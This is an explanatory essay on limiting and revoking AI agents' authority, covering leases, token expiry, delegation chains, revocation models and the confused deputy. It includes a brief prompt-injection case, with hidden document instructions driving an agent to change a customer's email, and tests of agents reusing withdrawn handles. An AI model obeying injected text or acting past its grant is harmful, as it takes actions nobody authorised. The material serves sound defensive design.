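A person or program has to switch the forwarder off. If the only administrator who can do that leaves early on Friday, or the network fails at 16:55, the forwarder stays on. A lease avoids this problem because it expires unless someone renews it.

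In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) designed time-limited rights, called leases, for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server only has to wait until the lease runs out, so it never needs to reach the holder to end the holder's rights.

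The holder can safely use a lease for slightly less time than the server grants. Gray and Cheriton's formula for this effective term is:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term that the server grants and t_c is the time for which the holder can rely on it. The message that grants the lease takes m_prop to travel, and each of the two computers takes m_proc to process it. The last quantity, ε, allows for differences between the two clocks. The holder stops a little early to ensure that it has stopped by the time the lease expires on the server.

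*Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?* pessimistically estimates that two computers' clocks can drift apart by up to 2,100 millionths of the elapsed time, which is about 1.3 seconds in 10 minutes and 3 minutes in 24 hours. If the message takes 0.2 seconds, including processing, a 10-minute lease has an effective term of about 598.5 seconds, and a 24-hour lease has one of about 23 hours and 57 minutes.

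In Gray and Cheriton's system, the leaseholder decides for itself when to stop, which is fine as long as it can be trusted. They promise correct behaviour only under "non-Byzantine" failures, in which computers may crash and messages may disappear but no computer misbehaves. A company shouldn't assume that an agent will never misbehave, so the ordering system should check the lease's end time against its own clock whenever an order arrives. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue more generally for deciding whether to authorize each tool call, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start.

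With that check, the company can work out how long the agent could keep buying after the company decides to stop it. The purchasing grant lasts 104 hours, from Monday 09:00 to Friday 17:00. The table compares two lease terms, assuming that each renewal comes at the end of the previous term and that the ordering system limits the agent to spending 100 euros an hour.

| | 10-minute term | 24-hour term |
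| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewals during the week | 623 | 4 |
| Longest exposure after the decision | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Average exposure, if the decision comes at a random time | 5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Most the agent can spend during the longest exposure | about 17 euros | 2,400 euros |

Clock error can extend the exposure by 1.3 seconds with a 10-minute term and by 3 minutes with a 24-hour term. The last 24-hour lease starts on Friday at 09:00 and will run until Saturday morning unless the issuer cuts it to eight hours. With a 10-minute term, the sub-agent's credential would also have ended at 17:00.

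A computer can easily handle the 623 renewals. By Gray and Cheriton's model, even a short lease should remove most requests for permission. Suppose the agent renews only when it needs access and its lease has run out. If it uses the ordering system R times a minute on average, each renewal covers 1 + R × t_c uses, with t_c in minutes. At one use a minute, a 10-minute lease means that about one use in 11 requires a renewal. A 24-hour lease reduces that to about one in 1,441. The 10-minute lease therefore removes about 91 per cent of the requests, and extending it to 24 hours can remove at most 9 per cent more.

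A lease limits only how long the agent's authority lasts. The 17-euro figure in the table depends on the hourly spending limit. Without that limit, the agent could spend the full 10,000 euros in the first minute. A lease on the agent's own access also doesn't stop the Monday order, which runs under a service account.

### Short access tokens and long refresh tokens

Many online services already appear to use short leases. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program use a person's or company's account at another service. The program receives an access token to send with its requests. This token often lasts about an hour, but the program may also receive a refresh token, which lasts much longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens.

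Limiting access tokens to one hour protects against their theft, since a thief can use a stolen one for at most an hour. But whoever has a refresh token that lasts 90 days can use it to get 2,160 of these access tokens in a row, so the grant really lasts 90 days.

A lease is short only if somebody might refuse to renew it. With a refresh token, the issuing service normally renews access automatically as long as the token is valid, without anyone asking whether the customer still wants the program to have it. To end access, the customer or the service has to revoke the refresh token. Even then, an access token already in use may keep working until its one-hour lifetime ends, unless the service that receives it checks with the issuer.

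In August 2025 this kind of standing access led to a large data theft. Drift, a website chat assistant owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

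Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the attacker had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. From there the attacker got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. The customers had connected Drift to their accounts earlier, and the connections still worked that August, so the attacker could use them without any new mistake by the customers.

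Revoking the tokens stopped further exports through them, but the attacker already had the data. According to Google, the attacker searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. Revoking the tokens didn't disable those keys, so the customers had to replace them too.

The purchasing company should therefore ask how long every credential that can produce another credential lasts. If the agent's access token lasts 10 minutes but its refresh token lasts until Christmas, the company has granted access until Christmas. It can set the refresh token to expire on Friday at 17:00, or keep it in a separate service that checks the company's own records before each renewal.

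A credential can also stay valid only while a program keeps sending a heartbeat, a signal repeated at regular intervals. Deochake proposed these heartbeat-bound credentials in 2026. If the signal comes every 30 seconds and the service allows two missed signals, access ends about 90 seconds after the last one, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

The signal should come from something that stops when the company's permission stops, such as the service that keeps the record of the grant. If the purchasing agent sends its own signal, its credential will last as long as it keeps running, which doesn't help if it is still running on Friday evening. A signal from the purchasing agent could be useful for the sub-agent's credential, because the sub-agent would then lose its access when the purchasing agent stopped.

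### Ending access when the task is done

An expiry time of Friday at 17:00 is only a guess about when the agent will have finished. If the agent makes its last purchase on Wednesday at 15:00, it keeps access it doesn't need for another 50 hours. Ending the grant when the task ends would avoid this, but one supplier that never confirms an order could then keep the grant open for months. A company can use both conditions and end the grant at whichever comes first.

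Authority that ends with the task is an old idea. Redell's thesis includes a way for one program to lend capabilities to another for the length of a single call. The calling program marks the capabilities it is only lending. The operating system passes on revocable versions, keeps a record of them, and revokes them when the called program returns its result. This works well because the operating system handles the return itself, so it doesn't have to rely on a report that the call has ended.

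An agent's task has a much vaguer end. PORTICO, which Santos-Grueiro built for coding agents, deals with this by letting only certain events count. In the paper's main example, an agent has to pass a new timeout setting from one file of a program to another. At first it can use only the first file, the test for that file and the command that runs the test. The rest follows a cycle:

- Request: the agent asks for access to the second file. PORTICO compares the request with a contract that somebody wrote before the task began. The contract lists this file as one that the agent may ask for.
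- Grant: PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for the named files and operations and only under this grant.
- Use: the agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
- Closure: the tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handles. If the agent tries one again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The agent can't close or extend a grant by claiming to have finished. PORTICO accepts the result of a test that it ran itself, a change of phase in the surrounding workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the agent writes that a subgoal is complete, PORTICO only logs the text. Similarly, the company would count a confirmation it received directly from a supplier and ignore the purchasing agent's own report that it has bought everything.

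The ten late attempts described earlier, which PORTICO refused and the system without withdrawal allowed, were only attempts to reread a file. Santos-Grueiro also tested more harmful actions in six runs. In each run, a language model used a handle legitimately and then, after closure, was told to use it again to write a file, change version-control data or send something over the network. PORTICO blocked all six actions, and the system without withdrawal carried them all out.

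At closure, PORTICO removes the handle from the options the agent sees and refuses it if the agent tries it anyway. The refusal seems to matter more, because a version that kept a broad range of options visible but made the same checks before acting also carried out none of the six. Hiding options had no consistent effect on how often the agent tried something forbidden. In one set of tests, PORTICO blocked 67 attempts and the version with more visible options blocked 84, but in another set the numbers were 48 and 39.

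These results depend on several assumptions. Every action has to go through PORTICO, and its catalogue of tools has to describe correctly what each action does, which can be difficult for a command typed into a shell. PORTICO must also process a closure before it processes the agent's next request. If it has already approved an action when the closure arrives, the action can still take effect unless something checks the handle again just before then. The contract also has to be right, because PORTICO will grant too much if the contract allows too much. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long people need to write a good contract.

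### The cost of interrupting useful work

One objection to short grants is that they stop agents from doing their jobs, and Santos-Grueiro's results partly support it. In a set of coding tasks that often needed extra files, agents that could never ask for more access completed 21 per cent. With PORTICO's requests and closures they completed 87 per cent, and with a fixed list of permissions 97 per cent, though some of the fixed-list runs went beyond what the task allowed.

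The gap was larger in a supplementary test on real software projects. The agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases when PORTICO withdrew access at closure, and in all 42 when they kept it for the whole task. None of the runs under PORTICO broke the contract. Santos-Grueiro attributes the 11 failures to contracts that closed a grant too early or gave no trusted way to reopen it, and to agents that didn't ask again. Better contracts and agents would presumably prevent some of these failures, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

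Short leases are also vulnerable to outages of the renewal service. If that service is down for 15 minutes on Wednesday, every agent with a 10-minute lease will lose access for at least part of that time, while an agent with a 24-hour lease probably won't be affected. Renewing early helps a little. An agent that renews a 10-minute lease every five minutes can keep its access through an outage of just under five minutes, but it needs about 1,250 renewals in the week. For longer outages, the company has to choose between lost work and a longer exposure. Ten minutes seems reasonable for an agent that spends money, and much too short for one that runs backups.

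Some users need to know that their access will last. Redell suggests a rental service that would guarantee the owner that access ends when the rental contract expires, and guarantee the renter that the owner can't withdraw it sooner. The purchasing company could make a similar promise for a single order, so that once the agent has started to pay, the payment may go through even if the lease runs out a few seconds later. The promise should cover as little as possible, because the company can't change its mind during those seconds.

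That leaves the purchases still unfinished at 16:50 on Friday. With 24-hour credentials, the sub-agent gets an extra day to complete them, even though nobody at the company agreed to it. With 10-minute leases that can't be renewed past 17:00, somebody has to decide whether the sub-agent may finish them. An employee might review the list, drop two purchases that can wait, and give the sub-agent until 18:00 to finish the other three, for at most 600 euros.

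## Limiting what delegates receive and withdrawing it from them

The employee can authorize the sub-agent until 18:00 on Friday because the employee's own authority to buy doesn't end that day. At 16:50, the purchasing agent had only ten minutes of authority left to delegate, but the company's credential service gave every credential the same lifetime without checking when the requester's access would end.

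Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds, whether over fewer resources, for fewer operations or for less time. A delegate's term may not end later than its delegator's. In *A Decentralized Temporal Authorization Model*, Bertino, Bettini and colleagues (1996) built this rule into a database model in which every permission covers a time interval. A user who may read a file from Monday to Friday can let someone else read it on Tuesday, or on all five days, but not on Saturday.

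Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies the idea to whole chains of agents. Suppose that link number i in a chain allows the operations Cᵢ until the time eᵢ. The agent at the end of the chain may then perform only the operations that every link allows, and only until the earliest end time:

C = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

e = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

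In the purchasing case, the earliest end time is the purchasing agent's, Friday at 17:00, so the sub-agent gets ten minutes. Any sub-agent it starts also stops at 17:00. In Tallam's reference implementation, the check took less than ten microseconds and gave the right result in every trial, but Tallam hasn't yet tested the design with working agents.

Spending caps also have to limit what sub-agents can spend in total. If the purchasing agent has 2,000 euros left and starts five sub-agents with a cap of 2,000 euros each, each cap is within the agent's own limit, but together the sub-agents can spend 10,000 euros. The company has to divide the 2,000 euros among them or make the ordering system count all their purchases against one balance.

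### Tokens that can only become narrower

A service can apply the limits set along a delegation chain only if it can read them. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are credentials that contain these limits as conditions. Any holder can add conditions to a macaroon but cannot remove existing ones.

Suppose the ordering system has a secret key k. The company creates a token for the purchasing agent with a deadline, and the agent adds a restriction of its own before passing the token to the sub-agent:

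s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "before Friday 17:00")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "toner only")

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code, from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. The sub-agent receives the identifier, the two conditions and s₂. When it places an order, the ordering system recalculates all three codes from k, compares the last one with s₂, and checks both conditions. The sub-agent can add a condition by calculating s₃. To remove the deadline, it would need s₀, which the company never gave anyone.

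If the purchasing agent adds "before Saturday 16:50", nothing changes, because the Friday deadline still applies. Even if the agent passes on its own macaroon without adding anything, the sub-agent's access ends at 17:00.

Some commercial services work in a similar way. According to *Access Revocation*, by the cloud storage company Storj, customers can derive restricted grants from a primary one. Deleting the primary grant immediately invalidates everything derived from it. Customers can also revoke a single restricted grant, which ends any grants derived from it too.

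All this fails if the agent can obtain a fresh token without the old conditions, as it did at 16:50. Renewal can have the same effect, as it does with refresh tokens: if each renewal restarts the clock, a sub-agent with a ten-minute credential can keep buying all weekend. The service should calculate the new end time like this:

new end = min(time of renewal + normal term, end of the original grant)

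A renewal at 16:55 then gives the sub-agent five minutes, and a request at 17:01 fails. Zhu and Wang apply the same rule to reactivating or enlarging authority as to issuing it, so the issuer has to check each time that the original grant is still current.

If an issuer refuses to renew a token, the token already in use still works until it expires. According to the OAuth guide *Revoking Access*, the issuer can cut it off sooner by sending a list of revoked tokens to the services that accept its tokens.

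### Revoking a chain of grants

A Friday deadline helps little if the company changes its mind on Wednesday. The company then has to withdraw the authority from every agent that received it through the purchasing agent, without cutting off agents that also received it from another source. Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s.

System R was an experimental IBM database in which the creator of a table could grant others the privilege to read or change it. A grant could include the "grant option", which let the recipient pass the privilege on. In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, Griffiths and Wade (1976) specified that revoking a grant should leave everyone's privileges as they would have been if the grantor had never made it.

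In their main example, A, B and C each give user X some privileges on a table of employees, with the grant option, and X passes privileges on to Y:

| Time | From | To | Privileges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | A | X | read, insert |
| 20 | B | X | read, delete |
| 25 | X | Y | read, insert, delete |
| 30 | C | X | read, delete |

At time 35, B revokes its grant. X loses nothing, because A's grant still allows X to read and insert, and C's grant still allows X to delete. The system then looks up X's earliest remaining source for each privilege. For reading and inserting, this is A's grant at time 15, which X already had when it authorised Y at time 25, so Y keeps both privileges. For deleting, it is now C's grant at time 30. Without B's grant, X couldn't have passed on the delete privilege at time 25, so Y loses it. If Y had passed that privilege on, the system would repeat the procedure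 for Y's grants.

Comparing the times of grants also prevents users from preserving each other's access after the original grant is revoked. Suppose A authorises X at time 10, X authorises Y at 20, and Y authorises X at 30. If A revokes its grant and the system checks only for another source, X and Y both keep their access because each has a grant from the other. If the system also compares times, it revokes the grant X made at 20, because X's only remaining source dates from 30. Y then has no source, so the system revokes Y's grant to X too.

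The original system had a flaw that Fagin corrected in 1978. If one user granted the same privilege to the same recipient twice, the system kept only the earlier time. The following sequence shows how this can go wrong, where P and Q each hold the privilege independently:

- Time 10: P authorises X.
- Time 20: X authorises Y.
- Time 30: Q authorises X.
- Time 40: X authorises Y again, and the system ignores this as a duplicate.
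- Time 50: P revokes its grant to X.

X's earliest remaining source dates from time 30, so the system cancels the grant X made to Y at time 20, and Y loses access. But X already had Q's permission when it made the second grant at time 40, so Y should have kept its access. Storing only the later time would cause a different error, because any access Y had passed on between 20 and 40 could appear to have no valid source. Fagin solved both problems by keeping both grants, and he proved that the corrected mechanism works.

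An agent system can easily mistake a second approval for a duplicate. If a manager approves a sub-agent on Monday and again on Wednesday under a new budget, a system that discards the Wednesday approval will cut off the sub-agent when the Monday budget ends.

Even with this correction, A can't always predict whether revoking X's grant will end Y's access, because A can't see X's other sources. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label their grants. If A gives X a grant labelled L1 and X passes it on to Y under the same label, Y loses that grant when A revokes X's, even if X has the same privilege from B. The purchasing company could label every credential with the week's mandate and then revoke the label.

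### Choosing how far a revocation reaches

Revoking a whole chain of grants can remove access that people still need. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, give the example of someone who is promoted and loses the old job's privileges. A cascading revocation also removes everything that person had granted to colleagues, and somebody has to grant it all again. The paper proposes a second kind of revocation that leaves the colleagues' access in place.

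Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the options along three dimensions. Each has two choices, which gives eight combinations.

| Dimension | Choice | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propagation: does it reach the recipient's own delegates? | local | A buyer changes jobs, and the assistants the buyer authorised keep their access |
| | global | An agent follows a fraudster's instructions, and its sub-agents lose access along with it |
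| Dominance: does it override other grantors? | weak | Purchasing withdraws a worker's access, and the worker keeps a separate grant from facilities |
| | strong | The head of purchasing also cancels the grants that the worker has from the head's subordinates |
| Resilience: does it block later grants? | delete | The company deletes an agent's grant, and a manager can issue a new one the next day |
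| | negative | The company records a ban that overrides new grants until somebody lifts it |

When the purchasing agent's week ends normally, the revocation should be global, so that its sub-agents stop too; weak, so that other departments' grants remain; and a deletion, so that the company can issue a new grant on Monday. If an attacker had taken over the agent, the company would probably want a strong, negative revocation.

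Under local revocation, the assistants' permissions need a new grantor when the buyer leaves, because every permission in this model must trace back to the owner of the resource. Aucher, Barker and colleagues note in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* that the recorded grantors may change for this reason.

The classification is more reliable than the definitions behind it. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini found cases where the result depends on which command happens to come first. Suppose A has authorised both B and C, and B is about to authorise C as well when A decides to revoke B's access with a strong, global deletion. C keeps its access if A acts first, but if B does, C loses all of it, including what A granted directly. Agents may issue such commands within milliseconds of each other, so nobody could predict the result. Cramer and Casini also reject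 revocations that are both weak and negative, because a revocation can't respect other people's grants while overriding them.

### Workers that serve two principals

Suppose the company's purchasing and facilities departments both use the same worker program to place orders. When the purchasing grant ends on Friday, the worker should keep placing orders for facilities.

VERA, a system for revoking agents' delegations, uses a simple rule for such cases. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow, or "edge", from each delegator to its delegate. Let reach(G) be all the agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to an original source of authority. If someone withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are:

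T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without". An agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation. If purchasing withdraws its delegation to the worker, a chain through facilities remains, so T is empty and the worker keeps running.

Simpler rules would stop either too much or too little. Shutting down everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the worker and interrupt facilities' orders, while searching only the company's own computers would miss a sub-agent that the worker had started at another company.

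Liu and colleagues tested these rules on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had several delegators. Across 1,960 simulated withdrawals, shutting down everything below the point of withdrawal was right in 35.7 per cent of cases, and it stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where another delegation should have kept it running. Searching only one organisation was right in 49.0 per cent of cases, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another organisation. VERA's rule was right every time because the researchers used it to define the right answer. They also wrote the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often companies would encounter these errors.

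When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the system should remove them all before checking which agents still have authority. Suppose purchasing and facilities have both delegated to the same worker, and both withdraw at 17:00. If the system checks each withdrawal separately against the delegation graph from 16:59, it finds each time that the other department still supports the worker, so the worker keeps running with no authority from anyone. In random graphs, this method missed at least one agent that had lost all its authority in about 21 per cent of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals.

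A service outside the company also needs a way to check that nobody has hidden a delegation that is still in force. In VERA, the delegating organisation signs each delegation, and the receiving organisation signs a complete list of the delegations its agent has accepted. Liu and colleagues forged 40 revocations by leaving out a delegation that was still in force, and the verifier rejected them all.

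VERA and System R can produce different results. In the System R example, Y lost the privilege to delete because C authorised X only after X had authorised Y. VERA ignores the order, so Y would keep the privilege through C's authorisation of X. VERA doesn't need the times of authorisations to detect circular support, because its graphs can't contain cycles. But System R's result seems safer here, because C had authorised nothing when X gave Y access and may not know that Y exists.

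### Which grant a job depends on

The worker may be allowed to keep running after one of its grants ends, but not to do everything that grant allowed. Suppose purchasing let it spend 2,000 euros per order and facilities allows only 500. When purchasing's grant ends on Friday at 17:00, a 900-euro order that the worker accepted under it is still waiting. A system that checks only whether the worker still has some valid authority will let the order through, even though only purchasing's expired grant allowed an order that large.

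Zhu and Wang therefore record authority separately for each piece of work. The record lists every minimal sufficient set of grants. A set is sufficient if its grants together authorise the work, and minimal if it would no longer be sufficient without any one of them. Here are three possible orders:

| Order | Minimal sufficient sets | When purchasing's grant ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toner, which either department may buy | {purchasing}, {facilities} | can continue under facilities |
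| A printer, which needs both departments | {purchasing, facilities} | must stop |
| Laptops, which need purchasing and one of two managers | {purchasing, manager 1}, {purchasing, manager 2} | must stop |

If manager 1 withdraws instead, the laptop order can continue with manager 2's approval. A plain list of everyone who authorised an order couldn't distinguish these cases. A system that required every grant on the list would stop the toner order unnecessarily, and one that accepted any single grant would let the printer order through without purchasing's approval.

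The record also shows which set of grants the work is currently using. If the worker took on the toner order under purchasing's grant, facilities' grant is only a possible replacement until the system rebinds the order to it. Rebinding requires a fresh decision and unchanged work. The replacement set must also exclude the ended grant and contain only current grants. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, the replacement grant had a new version since the work began, and only that version counted. The system switches grants in a single step and issues a receipt that can be used only once.

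The 900-euro order fails this test because facilities' grant doesn't cover it. The three purchases the employee approved on Friday can pass it, because the employee has authority to buy them and made a new decision about exactly those three. The sub-agent can then continue until 18:00 without using the purchasing agent's expired authority.

An independent grant can also preserve access that nobody wants. In Microsoft's permission system, an application may have two grants to act for the same user, one from that user and one from an administrator on behalf of everybody. If the user withdraws only their own consent, the application may still be able to act for them. Before relying on a revocation, the company should therefore check for other grants that cover the same access and ask whether anyone still needs them.

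### Sub-agents without a supervisor

A sub-agent can keep running after its supervising agent has gone. Zhu and Wang cite tests of agent frameworks in which cancelling work left such "orphans" behind. Whether an orphan can do anything important depends mainly on how it got its access.

Aucher and colleagues distinguish between giving a delegate its own privilege, which can survive the loss of the delegator's, and letting it act by proxy, exercising the delegator's privilege through the delegator. A sub-agent that sends every order through the purchasing agent can't buy anything once the purchasing agent stops, but one with its own credential can continue for as long as the credential works.

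Suppose the purchasing agent crashes on Wednesday at 11:00, while its grant is still valid. If the sub-agent's credential depends only on the grant, the sub-agent can keep buying unsupervised for another 54 hours. If the credential depends on a heartbeat from the purchasing agent, access ends within a minute or two, perhaps halfway through an order. A reasonable compromise would let the sub-agent finish its current order but start no others, and would end its access after 15 minutes unless another supervisor takes over. The new supervisor must already have enough authority of its own, because taking over a sub-agent confers none.

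If the company instead stops the purchasing agent because it has been behaving strangely, the sub-agents may be working on bad instructions and should normally lose their access too. The administrator should revoke the grant before killing the process. If the administrator kills the process first, the sub-agents can use the grant to obtain new credentials until it is revoked.

Orphans on other companies' computers are harder to deal with. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation loses its "unilateral reach" when its agents work in an environment it shares with others. The purchasing company can't kill a process on a supplier's machine. It can still refuse the orphan's requests at its own ordering system, which will also reject the orphan's token once it expires, wherever the orphan runs. But if the orphan orders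 directly through an account with the supplier, the company needs the supplier's help to stop it.

### Bans and depth limits

The company could avoid many of these problems by forbidding the purchasing agent to delegate at all, because it would then have only one agent to cut off on Friday. System R could enforce such a rule by rejecting any attempt to pass on a privilege that had been granted without the grant option.

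However, a ban limits permission more than authority. The purchasing agent could place orders on behalf of a sub-agent that has no permission of its own, just as Miller's Alice writes to a file whatever Bob requests. It could also share its password with the sub-agent, which would be worse than open delegation because the sub-agent would have the agent's full access and the company would have no record of it. Griffiths and Wade acknowledged a similar limit in their system, which didn't try to stop authorised users from copying data for unauthorised ones.

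A ban on sub-agents can also make each agent more powerful. An agent that only compares prices doesn't need to be able to place orders, but if the purchasing agent has to do both jobs itself, the program that reads suppliers' web pages can also spend the company's money. An agent's motives for creating sub-agents matter too, but even a well-behaved agent may have good reason to split its work this way.

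A depth limit is less strict. It might let the purchasing agent start sub-agents that can't start any of their own. This makes the chain easier to understand, but it doesn't restrict the number of agents at each level. If every agent may start ten others, a limit of one level allows 10 sub-agents, two levels allow 110, and three allow 1,110. A limit on the total number of sub-agents would control this growth more directly.

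Depth limits can make access decisions faster to compute, but this matters only in some systems. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues studied lasting bans that override grants from people further down the chain. They found that two earlier definitions of such bans could admit a user who should have been kept out. With a safe definition, deciding who has access is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem becomes manageable if chains have a fixed maximum length or each agent has only one delegator. Without such bans, VERA took about 2 milliseconds to work out the effect of a revocation among 2,000 agents and under half a second to check the signed proof, so a company with a few dozen agents doesn't need a depth limit for speed.

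For the purchasing agent, a sensible policy would allow one level of sub-agents and perhaps five in total, all drawing on the same 10,000-euro balance. The credential service would record each sub-agent and copy the Friday deadline into its token. It would not let the purchasing agent delegate any credential that can create other credentials, because an agent holding one could start a new chain of credentials without the deadline.

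## Preventing other programs from acting on expired requests

A deadline in a token limits only the programs that use the token. The scheduler places the Monday order through a service account with its own right to buy and no end date, not with a token from the purchasing agent. The supplies would still arrive even if the company ended the agent's grant on time, along with every credential the agent passed on. Security researchers call a program like the scheduler a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for a requester who has no right to the result.

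### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted to know which language features people used, so the compiler also wrote statistics to a file in that directory called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

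Users could name a file to receive debugging output. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information, and one user learned its name:

1. The user ran the compiler, as customers were allowed to do, and named BILL as the debugging file.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
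4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the bills.

The system correctly checked that the user was allowed to run the compiler and that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. But it never checked whether the user was allowed to write to BILL.

Hardy finds problems with all the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write in SYSX either, since someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. A rule against writing to BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added a sensitive file. The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when Tymshare granted the compiler the licence to write statistics. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every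 place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, but could not specify to the operating system which one to use. The user chose the file and the compiler opened it under Tymshare's licence, with nothing linking the choice of file to the authority used to open it. In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list discussion among capability specialists, Karp (2026) says that a confused deputy uses its own permissions on a resource that somebody else designated.

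### An expired request with a permanent login

The Monday order has the same structure:

| | Tymshare | Purchasing company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deputy | the compiler | the scheduler |
| Deputy's own authority | a licence to write anywhere in SYSX | a service account that may buy |
| Requester | the user | the purchasing agent |
| Requester's choice | the output file | the supplier, goods and amount |
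| Missing check | the user's right to write to that file | whether the agent's grant is still valid |

When the job first runs, the ordering system checks that the service account may buy and that 300 euros is within its limit. Both checks pass, and neither depends on the agent's grant, so they would pass even if the company deleted the agent's account.

Unlike Tymshare's user, who presumably never had the right to write to BILL, the purchasing agent had the right to buy supplies when it scheduled the order on Thursday. The request became improper at 17:00 on Friday, although nobody had changed it.

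The result is worse if the agent can still edit the job after its grant ends. Suppose the service account may spend 2,000 euros per order. From Friday at 18:00 the agent can't buy anything itself, but it can raise the scheduled order from 300 to 1,900 euros, and the service account will pay. In Miller's terms, the agent no longer has permission to buy, but it still has the authority to spend 1,900 euros a week.

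### Four defences and their costs

Hardy's remedy is to pass the right together with the name. The compiler would have one capability for STAT and would receive another from the user for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL could not pass the compiler a capability for it. Unix programmers can do something similar. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a separate launcher program that opens the debugging file and gives the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file.

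The agent would have to share its own access to the ordering system with the scheduler, through the forwarder that the company switches off on Friday. The Monday order would then fail. This works only if the company can withdraw the right that the agent passes on. A Unix file descriptor would be a poor choice, because Unix checks permissions when a program opens a file, and the descriptor keeps working even if an administrator changes the permissions later.

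The right also has to be narrow. Bucci and colleagues point out that if a delegation covers several resources, the requester must name the intended one separately, which recreates the original weakness. They solve this by deriving a delegation for that one resource and sending it with the request. The scheduler would therefore need a reference to one standing order with one supplier, instead of general access plus a supplier's number.

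Old software is the main obstacle. Most existing services decide whether to grant a request based on the requester's identity, and many agents exist too briefly to get accounts of their own. Bucci and colleagues expect the servers that connect agents to these services to use a longer-lived identity instead, such as that of the person who assigned the task, which would give the agent's requests an authority that outlasts the agent.

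A service can also act with the requester's authority instead of its own. Tymshare tried this by adding a command to "switch hats", so that the compiler could use its licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. An attempt to send debugging output to BILL would then fail, as it should. But Hardy found that some programs soon needed more than two hats, and that programs needed authority for things other than files. The requester also takes a risk, because a program that can use all of someone's authority can abuse it. In the purchasing case, the scheduler would have no authority to use on Monday, so the order would stop. Any backup the agent had scheduled would also stop, unless somebody had taken it over by then.

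A service can act with a requester's authority only if it knows who made the request, and many services don't. Close's *ACLs don't* (2009) argues that access control lists can't make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. Cross-site request forgery, a common attack on websites, exploits this. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, the browser adds the visitor's login, and the other site can't tell that the visitor never asked for it.

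The company can supply the missing information from its inventory, which lists the agent and the grant behind each job. Ordinary logs often omit this information. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, Bob asks Alice to let Carol read a file, and the log shows only that Alice gave Carol access. A better log would help establish who was responsible, but it wouldn't stop an order unless the ordering system also checked that the recorded grant was still valid.

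Such checks can conflict with privacy. In the discussion Miller (2026) began with *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Karp objected that a deputy may not be allowed to know what a requester can access, for example under American health privacy law. The company can reduce this problem by using a separate service that reports only whether a given grant covers a given order.

Even a complete record of who delegated what doesn't prove that anyone wanted the result. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a document. Hidden instructions in the document lead the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. All the credentials are valid, but nobody asked for either action. Kale proposes that the software around the model sign a record of the user's request and the intended operation,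 and that each tool refuse calls that don't match it. This should work well for specific requests like "order two boxes of toner" but badly for open-ended ones like "keep the office supplied", which could justify almost any order. The signed record also needs an end date, or a request made today will still justify an order next year.

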